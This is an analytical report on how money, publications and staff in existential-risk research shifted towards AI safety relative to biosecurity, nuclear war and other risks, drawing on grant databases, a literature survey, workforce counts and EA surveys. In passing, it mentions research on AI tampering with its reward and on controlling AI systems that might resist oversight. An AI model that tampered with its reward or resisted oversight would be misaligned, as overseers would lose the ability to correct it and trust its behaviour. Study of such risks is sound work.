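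Grants are often published late, which makes spending in recent years look too small. Maule estimated the 2022 total from grants dated up to June, on the basis that about 49% of the money in earlier years was dated in the first half of the year. Rubens at first reported a steady decline in effective altruist grants since 2022. Readers then pointed out that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. Rubens added the missing money and grants from other donors, and withdrew the claim of a decline. He warned that the new figures for 2024 and 2025 were not comparable with those for earlier years.

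Databases that update automatically can still miss grants. *EA Grants Database* (Foerster, 2026) presented a site that a script can refresh in seconds. A user soon noticed that it showed no Coefficient Giving grants after September, although the funder's pages listed newer ones. Foerster corrected the error the same day.

Funders also give money to each other. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, so adding the two funders' grants would count some dollars twice. McAleese subtracted the overlap from Open Philanthropy's total. Maule and Rubens had the same problem with money that Open Philanthropy gave through GiveWell. Maule subtracted it from GiveWell's total and Rubens subtracted it from Open Philanthropy's, which is one reason their figures differ.

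McAleese's chart omits smaller funders, universities and companies. He separately estimated that four AI companies spent about $32 million a year on safety, two-thirds of what Open Philanthropy spent in 2023. He also left out a $665 million cryptocurrency donation to the Future of Life Institute in 2021, about twice the total he found for Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants.

Some work could count as either AI safety or biosecurity. In 2024, Open Philanthropy's AI team spent about $25 million on tests of what AI systems can do, including whether they could help someone start a pandemic. Coefficient Giving called for biosecurity proposals in 2026 partly because AI could make it easier to develop new biological weapons. Counting the entire $25 million as biosecurity would lower AI's share of the 2024 total from 85% to 72%. The actual overlap is smaller because only some of those tests concerned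 biology, so it cannot explain AI's lead.

### Whether AI money replaced other grants

AI's share of grant money can rise even if no other subject loses funding. If biosecurity receives $30 million every year while AI's funding grows from $30 million to $170 million, AI's share of their combined funding rises from 50% to 85%.

Rubens thought something like this had happened at Open Philanthropy. A commenter on his update suggested that most catastrophic-risk money now went to AI, with "some breadcrumbs for pandemics" and almost nothing for other dangers. After a quick check, Rubens replied that AI was getting more money than in the previous five years or so, and the rest about the same.

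Florian Jehn replied that this did not match what was happening to well-known organisations in the field. ALLFED had cut back heavily, and CSER and GCRI had shrunk. The Future of Humanity Institute had closed, though Jehn noted that money was not explicitly the reason. He asked where the funding outside AI was going if it had stayed constant.

Much of the money probably went to biosecurity. Rubens acknowledged that his breakdown covered only Open Philanthropy. Since 2016, Open Philanthropy had planned at most one-off grants for catastrophic risks other than AI and biosecurity. None of the three shrinking organisations specialises in biosecurity, so Open Philanthropy could keep its biosecurity grants steady while they ran short of money.

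The few available figures fit Rubens's reading. If Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants from early 2022 were about half of that year's total, as Maule's method assumes, the full year came to roughly $29 million, close to the $30 million Open Philanthropy committed in 2024. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because $10 million of the 2022 money was for other grantmakers to distribute, and Open Philanthropy might not have given that every year.

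Jehn's organisations depended more on what other funders did. The analyst who sorted the SFF's grants had the impression that it used to support a wider range of work, including nuclear risk and preparation for catastrophes of all kinds, though nobody seems to have sorted the earlier rounds in the same detail. The analyst estimated that such work received at most $292,000 in 2025. The SFF has typically distributed $30–40 million a year recently, so a larger share for AI leaves less for everything else.

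The collapse of FTX removed another source of money, the Future Fund, which in five months had given as much to biosecurity as Open Philanthropy committed in all of 2024. Total biosecurity funding in the field may therefore have fallen after 2022, even though Open Philanthropy's did not. The FTX money disappeared because the company went bankrupt, not because AI displaced it.

On this evidence, Open Philanthropy mostly added AI funding to its existing biosecurity funding, while the SFF probably moved some money from smaller subjects to AI. Neither conclusion is certain, because no public dataset covers every funder and every risk over the whole period.

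Spending on AI may have held back biosecurity even though the biosecurity budget stayed steady. Open Philanthropy might have expanded biosecurity earlier without its commitment to AI. In 2026, Coefficient Giving still described staff time as the main limit on its work, and the people it hires to assess AI grants could have assessed biosecurity grants instead. Its chief executive wrote in March 2026 that it still faced "some zero-sum budget decisions" between funds.

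Rubens suggested that some of the AI money may have come at the expense of causes outside existential risk. His first version described a squeeze on global health funding, but he later said that he no longer endorsed some of his observations. Global health still receives some of the largest grants. In 2026 Coefficient Giving announced its largest grant ever, $276 million with GiveWell, for malaria bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

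### Share of the field and total funding

AI receives 85% of this field's money, but a danger that receives almost none of it can still have far more funding overall than AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts philanthropic spending on climate change at $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times its estimate for AI safety and security in 2024. Governments also spend billions on biosecurity.

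The climate comparison also suggests that the public records are incomplete. Dividing $9–15 billion by 20 gives $450–750 million for AI safety in 2024, roughly three to four times the $168 million that Open Philanthropy committed. Either other donors gave much more than their published grants, or the estimate is based on a wider definition of AI safety.

### The growth of 2026

Coefficient Giving warned in March 2026 that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. It wanted to use some of its limited staff time to create organisations that could use large sums later. By about September, it expected to commit more than $1 billion to AI in 2026. It committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025.

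Coefficient Giving spent faster mainly because it thought transformative AI might arrive within a few years and it expected a wave of new donors. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so the funder wanted them to grow before the new money arrived.

Some of the 2026 commitments cover several years of work, so the total for 2026 is higher than what the recipients will spend that year. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might resist oversight, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is to receive $68 million over three.

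Biosecurity funding has grown at a similar rate from a much smaller base. Coefficient Giving increased its biosecurity commitments from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. But it also approved a single grant of $160 million, about as much as all its biosecurity grants in those months, for Resolution, a new organisation for research on aligning AI with human intentions.

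Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, has grown even faster. It directed more than $60 million to reducing AI risk in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure. The total since 2018 listed on its website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June 2026. Some of this money may also be counted in other funders' totals.

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, became a major donor in 2026. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba announced that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". The programme covers engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Zaremba gave no breakdown, so the shares for AI safety and biosecurity are unknown. The foundation expects to spend $25 billion on this programme and on life sciences in the years ahead.

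## What the published literature is about

AI receives most of the field's grant money, but only about a quarter of the field's academic publications are mainly about AI. The publication figure comes from *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025), the first systematic survey of the field's literature. Florian Jehn, who had asked where the funding outside AI was going, works at ALLFED.

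### How the survey sorted the literature

In July 2024, Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly works, for every document that used the term "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". They found 3,437. They sorted these by "bibliographic coupling", which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same earlier works. A shared reference counts for less if many other documents cite it too:

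strength of link from one shared reference = 1 ÷ number of documents in the dataset that cite it

Suppose papers A and B both cite Bostrom's 2002 paper, which 100 documents cite, and a study of edible leaves, which only they cite. The link between them is therefore 1/100 + 1/2 = 0.51. Paper C is about AI and shares only Bostrom's paper with A, so the link between A and C is 0.01. A computer program then groups strongly linked documents, and would put A with B but not with C. Without the weighting, works that nearly everybody cites would make the groups less distinct.

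About half of the documents shared too few references with the others to join the main network. The researchers also dropped groups that had little to do with the subject, such as papers about the "existential risk" of an illness to one patient. That left 1,105 documents in ten clusters:

| Cluster | Typical subjects |
|---|---|
| Foundations | Definitions of existential risk, methods of estimating it, duties to future people |
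| Artificial intelligence | Loss of control, arms races, near-term harms, the moral status of digital minds |
| Climate change | Routes from warming to catastrophe, threats to security, dangers of geoengineering |
| Governance | International rules and institutions, especially for solar geoengineering |
| Pandemics | Lessons of COVID-19, the history of epidemics, public attitudes to risk |
| Transhumanism | Using technology to make people more moral or longer-lived |
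| Global resilience and food security | Feeding people after a disaster that blocks sunlight or stops industry |
| Risk management and mitigation | Connected crises, supply chains, regulation of new technology |
| Reasoning and risk | Mental biases in judging catastrophes |
| Emerging biotechnologies, emerging futures | Synthetic biology and its possible misuse |

References are an imperfect guide to a document's subject. Ord's *The Precipice*, which rates AI as the greatest risk, ended up in the food security cluster. The researchers also used their own judgement to name the clusters and decide which were relevant. In the public reviews of the preprint *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research* (2024), an anonymous referee considered the methods solid but thought others repeating the work would be unlikely to get exactly the same results.

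### Growth since 2010

The literature grew from about 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. AI was the most common subject, with climate change a close second. Before 2010, Foundations and Governance made up a larger share of the total. The proportions have stayed fairly similar since then, although Governance's share has steadily shrunk. The food security cluster began in 2015. In 2020 the total dipped while pandemic papers increased, probably because researchers had turned to COVID-19.

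If AI's share held steady at about a quarter, the number of AI documents rose from two or three in 2010 to nearly 40 in 2023, and publications on the other subjects together grew just as fast. The early shares are unreliable because in a year with ten documents, a single paper changes a subject's share by ten percentage points.

Jehn and colleagues still refer to "the dominance of the AI topic". They note that AI also appears in nearly all the other clusters, and that people outside the field probably worry much more about climate change and nuclear war. They attribute the emphasis on AI to the field's history, saying that much of its early work gave AI major attention and that this "has intensified over time". Their own figures show little sign of an increase in AI's share of publications since 2010.

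A second referee disputed an earlier version of this explanation because AI took up so little of Bostrom's 2002 paper and the 2008 book. The referee thought the focus on AI came later, after people had studied the subject more. That fits the grant records better than the publications, where AI's share seems to have been about as large in the early 2010s as in 2023.

### Nuclear war and other gaps

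Nuclear war has no cluster of its own. The dataset contains a few papers on it, including one in which Joshua Pearce and David Denkenberger argue that 100 nuclear weapons are enough for any country to deter an attack. But most nuclear research shares too few references with the field's literature for the method to connect the two.

Researchers have studied nuclear war since 1945, long before Bostrom defined existential risk, and have had little need for the field's terms, so the gap does not mean that they ignore the subject. Jehn and colleagues say their search probably missed recent simulations of nuclear winter and its effects on food. It also missed one of Jehn's own papers, on growing seaweed for food after a nuclear war, because the paper mentions neither term. Nuclear war is far more prominent outside the field. Jehn and colleagues cite a study of the United Nations' digital library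 in which 69% of mentions of existential hazards concerned nuclear war.

The survey found little work on asteroids, which is easier to understand now that astronomers have located nearly all the large ones. The lack of work on ecosystem collapse surprised the researchers more. They also found no documents that examined great-power war as a global catastrophic risk, although Ord considered it an important indirect source of existential risk.

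### A search with wider terms

An earlier project searched much more broadly. In *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning* (2020), Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues looked in Scopus, a database made up mainly of journal articles, for phrases such as "human extinction", "doomsday" and "end of the world". By August 2018 they had found 12,635 publications. They asked volunteers to read the titles and abstracts and pick out the publications about global catastrophes, meaning events that would kill at least about 10 million people. Fifty-one volunteers checked 10,001 publications, of which 2,313 were judged relevant by at least one volunteer.

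The volunteers often disagreed about what belonged to the field. At least two people checked 5,961 of the publications. Of these, 1,722 had at least one vote for relevance, but only 628 had two or more. Requiring one vote instead of two therefore makes the literature nearly three times as large.

Among publications that at least one person considered relevant, average agreement about relevance was 56%. Agreement was significantly higher for AI, climate change, biotechnology, biological disasters and cosmic disasters, with biotechnology highest at 74%. It was no different from the average for war and terrorism, ecosystem failure and geological disasters.

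Shackelford and colleagues suggested that some dangers might define the field more than others, and warned against marginalising the rest. They acknowledged that the dangers people recognised most readily might be the bigger ones. The volunteers were not a random sample, and eight of the 19 most active worked at CSER. Still, war and ecosystem collapse were marginal in both studies, even though they used different databases and methods. AI was central in both, along with other dangers.

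The bibliography could help show whether AI's share has risen since 2018. A machine-learning program searches for new publications likely to be relevant, and people then check them. CSER's *The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA)* offers the bibliography for download, along with monthly updates going back to June 2019. Because Scopus leaves out many books and popular works, a count based on the bibliography would miss part of the literature.

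### Why publications and grants differ

Much AI safety research never appears in academic databases, because researchers often publish it on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum. They also have little reason to use the term "existential risk" in a technical paper on a topic such as how an AI might tamper with its reward.

In *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), Kirchner and colleagues collected writing on AI alignment from blogs, reports, newsletters, wikis and recorded talks. Their full dataset came to 53.5 million words. The website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute alone supplied 479 articles, about three times as many documents as Jehn and colleagues found for the whole field in 2023, although the institute's articles had built up over many years. According to Jehn and colleagues, only a small fraction of the research Kirchner's team collected had appeared through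 ordinary academic channels.

These numbers exaggerate the difference, because a blog post usually takes less work than a journal article, and some of the collection was there only for comparison. But the search may have missed enough work to matter. Suppose AI accounted for 38 of 150 documents in a year. Raising AI's share to 85%, roughly its recent share of grants, would require about 635 AI documents, or 17 for every one the search found. That total is implausible for journal articles alone, but possible if forum posts count.

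The search also missed work on other dangers, and including all research on climate change or infectious disease would leave AI with a tiny share. But a count meant to show what the existential-risk field works on should add the missing AI research and only a small part of the missing climate research. Many of the people who write on alignment forums belong to the field and receive its grants, while most climate scientists and epidemiologists do not. Nobody seems to have published such a count for all the main dangers.

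Some documents outside the AI cluster are only loosely connected to existential risk, and including them lowers AI's share. Most papers in the Pandemics cluster use "existential risk" to mean anything very bad. They include a history of face masks and a study of fake news about COVID-19. The AI cluster has similar papers, for example on the use of AI in government offices. It also contains a few by sceptics who think the field should worry more about biotechnology or nuclear weapons. A more careful selection could therefore move AI's share in either direction.

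A few prolific authors also affect the totals. Seth Baum of GCRI and David Denkenberger of ALLFED have published the most documents in the dataset, and many of the other most prolific authors write about food security. A small group wrote most of the food security cluster, but this cannot explain much of the gap between publications and grants. AI is the largest subject, at about a quarter of the documents, so the food security cluster must be smaller. Removing it completely would raise AI's share to a third at most.

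Funding totals and publication counts also measure different things. AI grants pay for training, recruitment and tests of AI systems as well as research papers. A philosopher or climate scientist can write about existential risk on a university salary, without a grant from the field. Any paper that uses one of the two search terms counts towards the literature, whoever paid for the work.

AI looks more important if one counts citations instead of documents. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has more citations than his 2002 paper, the 2008 book or *The Precipice*. Some of those citations probably come from AI researchers outside existential-risk research, so the citation count is a better measure of the book's fame than of the field's priorities.

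The researchers had interests on both sides. Five of the nine worked at ALLFED or CSER, both of which had shrunk. The paper calls for more research on subjects other than AI, though not for less on AI. But Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety, paid for the work. The researchers published their data and code, so anyone can check the count.

Timing probably also explains part of the gap. In early 2022, AI received only about a quarter to a third of the combined longtermist grant money from Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, close to its share of publications. The clearest jump in AI grants came in 2025, but the last full year in the survey by Jehn and colleagues is 2023. Research takes time to carry out and publish, so most of the papers those grants pay for will appear too late to be counted in the survey.

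## Staff, careers and the move into AI governance after ChatGPT

About 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety and AI governance in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022, according to McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025). Governance and other non-technical work grew fastest. In the same period, several institutes that studied a wide range of catastrophes lost staff, and the best known of them closed. AI was clearly the cause in only one of these cases. It is also hard to tell how many people in the new AI jobs had previously worked on another danger.

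### Counting AI safety workers

Stephen McAleese, who had also added up AI safety grants, estimated the size of the AI safety workforce in 2022 and again in 2025. His figures are full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time count as one.

| Type of work | 2022 estimate | 2025 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | 300 | 600 |
| AI governance, policy and advocacy | 100 | 500 |
| **Total** | **400** | **1,100** |

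For the second estimate, McAleese listed 70 technical organisations and 49 non-technical ones. He looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then guessed how many people at each worked on AI safety. AI companies were the hardest to judge, because he had to estimate the size of their safety teams from their published research. He put Google DeepMind's at 30 people, but a reader thought it had more than 40.

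Other readers found larger errors. One pointed out that an organisation appeared twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other. Another thought dozens of organisations were missing. The estimates for past years had also risen. In 2022, the estimate of how many people had worked on technical safety in 2016 was under 50, but in 2025 it was over 100. A reader calculated that if later revisions followed the same pattern, the true number of technical staff in 2025 would be 50–100% higher than estimated, or between 900 and 1,200.

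The estimates for individual years are even less reliable, because McAleese assumed that every organisation had always been as large as it was in 2025. An organisation that grew from one person in 2015 to ten in 2025 counts as ten people throughout. He therefore estimated that there were about 50 technical researchers in 2015. Someone who knew the field then remembered at most 30, and McAleese agreed that the estimate was too high.

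McAleese calculated that technical staff had grown by 21% a year, or about 77% over three years. That is probably too low, because he overestimated the early years. Comparing his 2022 and 2025 estimates gives growth of 100%, which is probably too high, because the 2025 list included organisations that the 2022 list had missed. The true increase may be between 77% and 100%.

Technical work began to grow quickly around 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Non-technical work sped up around 2023. Because McAleese's method counts an organisation's whole staff from the year it began, the 2023 increase means that many governance organisations opened at about that time. Separately, the number of researchers listing "AI governance" as an interest on their Google Scholar profiles rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 by 2025. But people choose these labels themselves, and some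 may study privacy or business regulation and have no interest in existential risk.

There seems to be no comparable yearly count of the field's biosecurity or nuclear staff, so the share of its people who work on AI is unknown. Counting everyone who works on each danger would not measure that share, because it would include many people outside the field. The United Kingdom alone had an estimated 690,900 full-time green jobs in 2023, over 600 times McAleese's worldwide figure for AI safety.

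### What happened to the general institutes

Staff records from individual organisations provide some of the missing detail. The figures below come from Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) and the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began as a team within the FHI.

| Organisation | Earlier staff | Latest staff |
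|---|---|---|
| FHI | About 40, shortly before the pandemic | None; closed in April 2024 |
| GCRI (core team) | 5 in 2021–22 | 1 at the end of 2024 |
| GovAI | About 30 at the start of 2025 | 40 at the end of 2025 |

The FHI turned to AI more than a decade before ChatGPT. In its first years it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they spent much of their time on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because a European Union grant paid for it. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*. The FHI held its first AI conference in January 2011 and hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. Allan Dafoe arrived in 2017 to start an AI governance programme, which became the institute's largest team. The FHI also set up teams on biosafety and population ethics.

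Anders Sandberg, who worked at the FHI for most of its history, blames Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy for its closure. He describes rigid rules and slow decisions, and says that staff once had to read and write 308 emails to get a small grant paid into the institute's account. In 2020 the faculty stopped the FHI from raising money or hiring. Much of a £13.3 million grant from Open Philanthropy remained unspent, and researchers left without being replaced. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts.

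Sandberg warns that his history is incomplete and biased, and it leaves out the faculty's side. But nothing in it suggests that the FHI closed because it had lost money or staff to AI work. The AI governance team also suffered from the restrictions, and it left the university in 2021 to escape them. That team, GovAI, outlived the more general institute it came from, and by the end of 2025 it had as many full-time staff as the whole FHI had at its peak.

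GCRI declined for several reasons. Its co-founder Tony Barrett left in late 2024 for a job at the US government's cybersecurity agency, after which Seth Baum was the only member of the core team. Baum wrote that GCRI had struggled because others in the field preferred work on single risks to its work across all of them. He also took full responsibility and said he should have done many things much earlier. He had considered closing the institute. GCRI kept working on other subjects rather than moving wholly to AI to survive. Of its five publications in 2024, two were about AI and the others covered the origin of COVID-19, climate change and the value of diversity.

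At ALLFED, people lost their jobs as a direct result of the shift to AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had provided most of ALLFED's money for years. In *ALLFED emergency appeal*, Denkenberger (2025) wrote that ALLFED learned at the end of 2024 that it would receive much less because the fund was prioritizing AI safety more. He asked other donors for $800,000 and warned that without it ALLFED would have to halve its budget. In a review of the year, ALLFED (2025) confirmed that it had halved the budget and reduced its team in June. It did not say how many people left, and a headcount would be hard to interpret because many team members are volunteers.

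ALLFED's explanation for its cuts fits the fund's 2025 grants, most of which went to AI. ALLFED was asking for donations, so it had a reason to make its troubles sound dramatic, but it did go ahead with the cuts. Its case is stronger evidence than the general decline of the institutes that AI displaced other work, because ALLFED can name the funder and the reason.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an FHI administrator, helped set up CSER at Cambridge in 2012 and became its first executive director. CSER has continued to appoint people outside AI. An earlier version of its entry on the website of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSAP) lists Charlotte Hammer as a research affiliate. A later version, CSAP's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, lists her as an assistant professor in global risk and resilience, specialising in health security. Both versions also include Lara Mani,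 who studies volcanic risk, and the AI researcher John Burden. The lists are undated, so they cannot show when CSER shrank or which subjects lost the most people.

The Future of Life Institute was prominent in AI well before 2022. Sandberg mentions its AI conferences in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in 2017, both of which FHI staff attended.

### Careers in AI governance

Jade Leung belonged to the AI governance team at the FHI, a small university institute, when the team started in 2017. By November 2025 she was the British prime minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. Markus Anderljung of GovAI served as a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how companies can meet their legal duties.

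Leung and Anderljung had also worked on catastrophic risks more generally. In 2021 they and nine others wrote *Future Proof*, a report on how the United Kingdom could prepare for extreme risks. Still, Leung was already an AI specialist before ChatGPT was released and governments began to want her expertise.

Luca Righetti moved towards biosecurity. He joined GovAI in early 2025 and started its threat modelling team, which studies how people might use AI to cause harm. In one report, he estimated that the annual chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1% if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and plan an attack with it. That would mean about 12,000 more deaths a year in expectation. GovAI then announced that John Halstead would take over the team and Righetti would move to more practical biosecurity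 work.

Counting people by employer can also mislead. Such a count in 2025 would have put Righetti under AI governance, although much of his work was about disease. If many others do similar work, people who move from a biosecurity institute to an AI organisation may still be studying much the same danger.

Applications to GovAI's three-month fellowships give a better idea of how many people were trying to enter the profession. They rose from 9,700 in 2024 to 18,000 in 2025. GovAI's report gives the number of fellows in 2025 as 81 in one passage and 74 in another, so there were more than 200 applications per fellow. The number of places limited how many people could start working on AI governance.

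About 60% of former GovAI fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish. Most of the rest are studying, have temporary posts or work in other fields. Fellows from 2025 have gone to the AI Security Institute, think tanks, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. GovAI does not report what fellows did before they applied, so its figures don't show how many gave up work on pandemics and how many were graduates looking for their first job. Only the first group's move leaves fewer people working on other dangers.

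### Why AI governance drew people in

Governments created much of the new demand. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the United Kingdom announced the AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute. The European Union had to turn its AI Act into rules that companies could follow. Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director, wrote that expertise was normally "uncomfortably scarce" in the institutions making such decisions, especially government bodies. GovAI lent staff to the British technology ministry and to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries.

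AI companies needed similar advice. Many had adopted safety frameworks, which set out when a system would be too dangerous and what the company would do to prevent that. GovAI's researchers gave companies feedback on these frameworks and studied how outsiders could check whether companies followed them.

Donors helped pay for the new posts. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, nearly twice as much as in 2024, with about 60% going on staff. Its research team grew from 11 to 17. It also found that the profession needed more managers, fundraisers and communications staff, so for 2026 it opened a fellowship track for people who had done such work in other fields. That makes it easier for someone from a biosecurity or nuclear organisation to move to AI without becoming a researcher.

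Warnings about extinction also reached a wider public. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, declared in a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not rank AI above these older dangers, so someone could agree with it and still think that nuclear war deserved more staff. Longterm Wiki describes a survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, on why people disagreed with the statement. Some thought that other problems with AI should come first, and some doubted that AI could cause human extinction at all.

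### 80,000 Hours' decision of 2025

*80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025) announced on 20 March 2025 that the careers charity would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. The charity had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, when Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority, but had continued to research and promote careers in other areas.

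80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives three main reasons for the change. Staff thought AGI might arrive much sooner than most of them had expected five years earlier. They saw a chance to influence it before laws and norms were fixed. They also believed the charity was well placed to help more people use that chance, and that it did not yet have enough researchers and writers to cover AI safety properly.

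The charity said it would do "little to no investigation" into careers unrelated to AI, and told readers not to expect new articles on them for the foreseeable future. It kept its old articles online but might promote them less. Its job board would still list other jobs, but with a higher bar for inclusion. Biosecurity remained within its scope where AI affected it. Staff admitted that the change would leave other causes more neglected, and suggested that somebody might start a separate career service for biosecurity or nuclear security.

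The decision affected some parts of the organisation more than others. Its advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI, while its podcast had covered many subjects. Listing a nuclear job takes little time away from listing AI jobs, but a writer who spends a week on an article about nuclear careers can't spend that week writing about AI. The decision therefore affects other causes mainly through new research and writing, and the effect may take years to show in where people work.

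80,000 Hours called the decision a bet and said it did not think everyone should work on AI. In its original announcement, it said that companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030. After January 2026 the charity changed this to "within the next decade", because it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gave neither period a better than even chance. It kept its strategy, although a later date would leave more time for work that takes longer to produce results.

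### Opinion among effective altruists

The Effective Altruism Survey has asked members of the movement about their priorities since 2015. Respondents rate each cause on a five-point scale that runs from giving it no resources to making it the top priority. The 2024 survey had about 1,850 respondents. These are the results for the main causes:

| Cause | Top priority | Top or near-top priority |
|---|---|---|
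| AI risks | 35% | About 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | About 70% |
| Biosecurity | 15% | 62% |
| Animal welfare | 21% | About 55% |
| Climate change | – | 35% |
| Mental health | 5% | 19% |

In 2015 global health and poverty was far ahead of every other cause among effective altruists. According to *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*, it still received the most top-priority answers in 2019, followed by climate change and then AI, which had been ahead of climate change in 2018. By 2022 AI, global poverty and biosecurity had roughly equal average ratings.

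Most causes became more popular until about 2020 and then declined. Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that the ratings of climate change and nuclear security had both fallen to their lowest levels by 2024. Only the ratings of AI and animal welfare had risen steadily since the survey first included them.

The decline is clearer for climate change than for nuclear security. The 2022 survey recorded a large rise in nuclear security's rating since 2020, perhaps because of the war in Ukraine, and that rise does not fit well with a steady decline. Nuclear security had never been among the most popular causes. In both 2018 and 2019, it and mental health received the fewest top-priority answers. AI therefore did not take first place from nuclear war among effective altruists.

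ChatGPT cannot explain most of AI's rise in the survey either. AI's rating increased steadily between 2019 and 2022, and the 2022 survey ran in November and December, so people answered it either before ChatGPT's release or within a few weeks of it. The further increase by 2024 could reflect ChatGPT, new government interest or a change in who answered. Each survey reaches a different group of people, and about 3,000 rated the causes in 2022, over a thousand more than in 2024. If people who cared most about climate change left the movement, AI's average rating would rise without anyone changing their mind.

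Growing support for longtermism does not seem to explain why AI's rating rose between 2022 and 2024. Agreement that the long-term future is the most important consideration fell very slightly over the same period. People who expect powerful AI within ten years can worry about it for the sake of those already alive. Even so, respondents who gave AI a high rating wanted to spend much more than others on long-term causes.

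Members who described themselves as highly engaged gave AI higher ratings than less engaged members, who cared more about climate change and global health. Highly engaged people are probably more likely to take jobs in the movement's organisations, so staff may favour AI more than the membership as a whole does.

Members still wanted a more even split between AI and other existential risks than the funders' spending showed. In a follow-up survey of about 600 people in the winter of 2023–24, respondents on average wanted 23% of the movement's resources to go to AI and 16% to other existential risks, which would give AI about 59% of the existential-risk total. In 2024, 85% of what Open Philanthropy committed to AI and biosecurity went to AI.

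## Why COVID-19 did not displace AI

Existential-risk researchers had listed pandemics among the dangers from the start, and COVID-19 killed more than 20 million people in the four years from 2020. But AI remained their first priority.

Ord's *The Precipice*, which ranked AI above engineered pandemics, came out in March 2020, just as COVID-19 was hitting Britain and the United States hard. That month, Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) connected the book to the pandemic and took the failure to prepare for COVID-19 as a bad sign for how people would handle existential risks in general. Readers who agreed had a reason to worry more about every risk on Ord's list, but no particular reason to rank the risks differently.

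### What each explanation predicted

The explanations people give for AI's rise imply different reactions to a pandemic:

| Explanation of AI's rise | Expected reaction to COVID-19 |
|---|---|
| The field ranks dangers by their chance of causing extinction | Little change, because COVID could not cause extinction |
| The field follows vivid, recent events | A large move to pandemics |
| Funders look for neglected problems | A move away from pandemics if governments spend heavily on them, and towards them if not |
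| Progress in AI draws people in | Continued growth in AI, whatever happens with disease |
| Existing jobs, funders and friendships keep people where they are | Little change |

AI's continued lead is the clearest evidence against the idea that the field simply follows the news. It does little to distinguish between the other explanations, because several of them imply much the same result. People who moved towards AI in 2020 may also have been reacting to GPT-3, which OpenAI released in the first months of the pandemic.

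The field did react to COVID-19 in some ways. Jehn and colleagues found that the number of papers on pandemics rose in 2020. By late 2022, effective altruists rated biosecurity about as highly as AI.

### How large the pandemic was

The best measure of the damage is excess deaths, the number of deaths above what would have been normal without the pandemic. WHO's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) covers 2020 and 2021 and gives a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million. A newer WHO estimate, reported by NDTV, is 22.1 million from January 2020 to December 2023. With a world population of about 8 billion:

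22.1 million ÷ 8 billion ≈ 0.28%, or about 1 person in 360

The next table compares this with the thresholds that researchers have used:

| Threshold | Deaths needed | Compared with COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe (Bostrom and Cirkovic's example) | 10 million | Less than half |
| 1% of humanity | 80 million | 3.6 times |
| Catastrophe in the 2022 forecasting tournament (10% of humanity) | 800 million | 36 times |
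| Extinction in the tournament (fewer than 5,000 survivors) | About 8 billion | 360 times |

COVID was a global catastrophe by the field's looser standard. The Future of Humanity Institute had used an influenza pandemic as its example of a disaster with 10 million deaths. According to Down To Earth's *COVID-19*, the WHO now puts excess deaths at 10.4 million in 2021 alone.

COVID came nowhere near causing human extinction. Ord said in his 2024 talk that it "was not an existential risk", and people who rank dangers only by their chance of ending humanity had little reason to disagree. Someone who ranks them by expected deaths this century would draw a different lesson, because the pandemic had killed 22 million people and AI had caused no comparable death toll.

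### Natural and engineered pandemics

The field also distinguished COVID from the kind of pandemic it feared most. Natural selection does not favour the deadliest possible virus, and 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* points out that societies have recovered from outbreaks that killed half their people. Giving What We Can's *Improving biosecurity and pandemic preparedness* describes the extinction risk from natural pathogens as relatively low and notes that some groups, such as Antarctic researchers and submarine crews, are exceptionally isolated.

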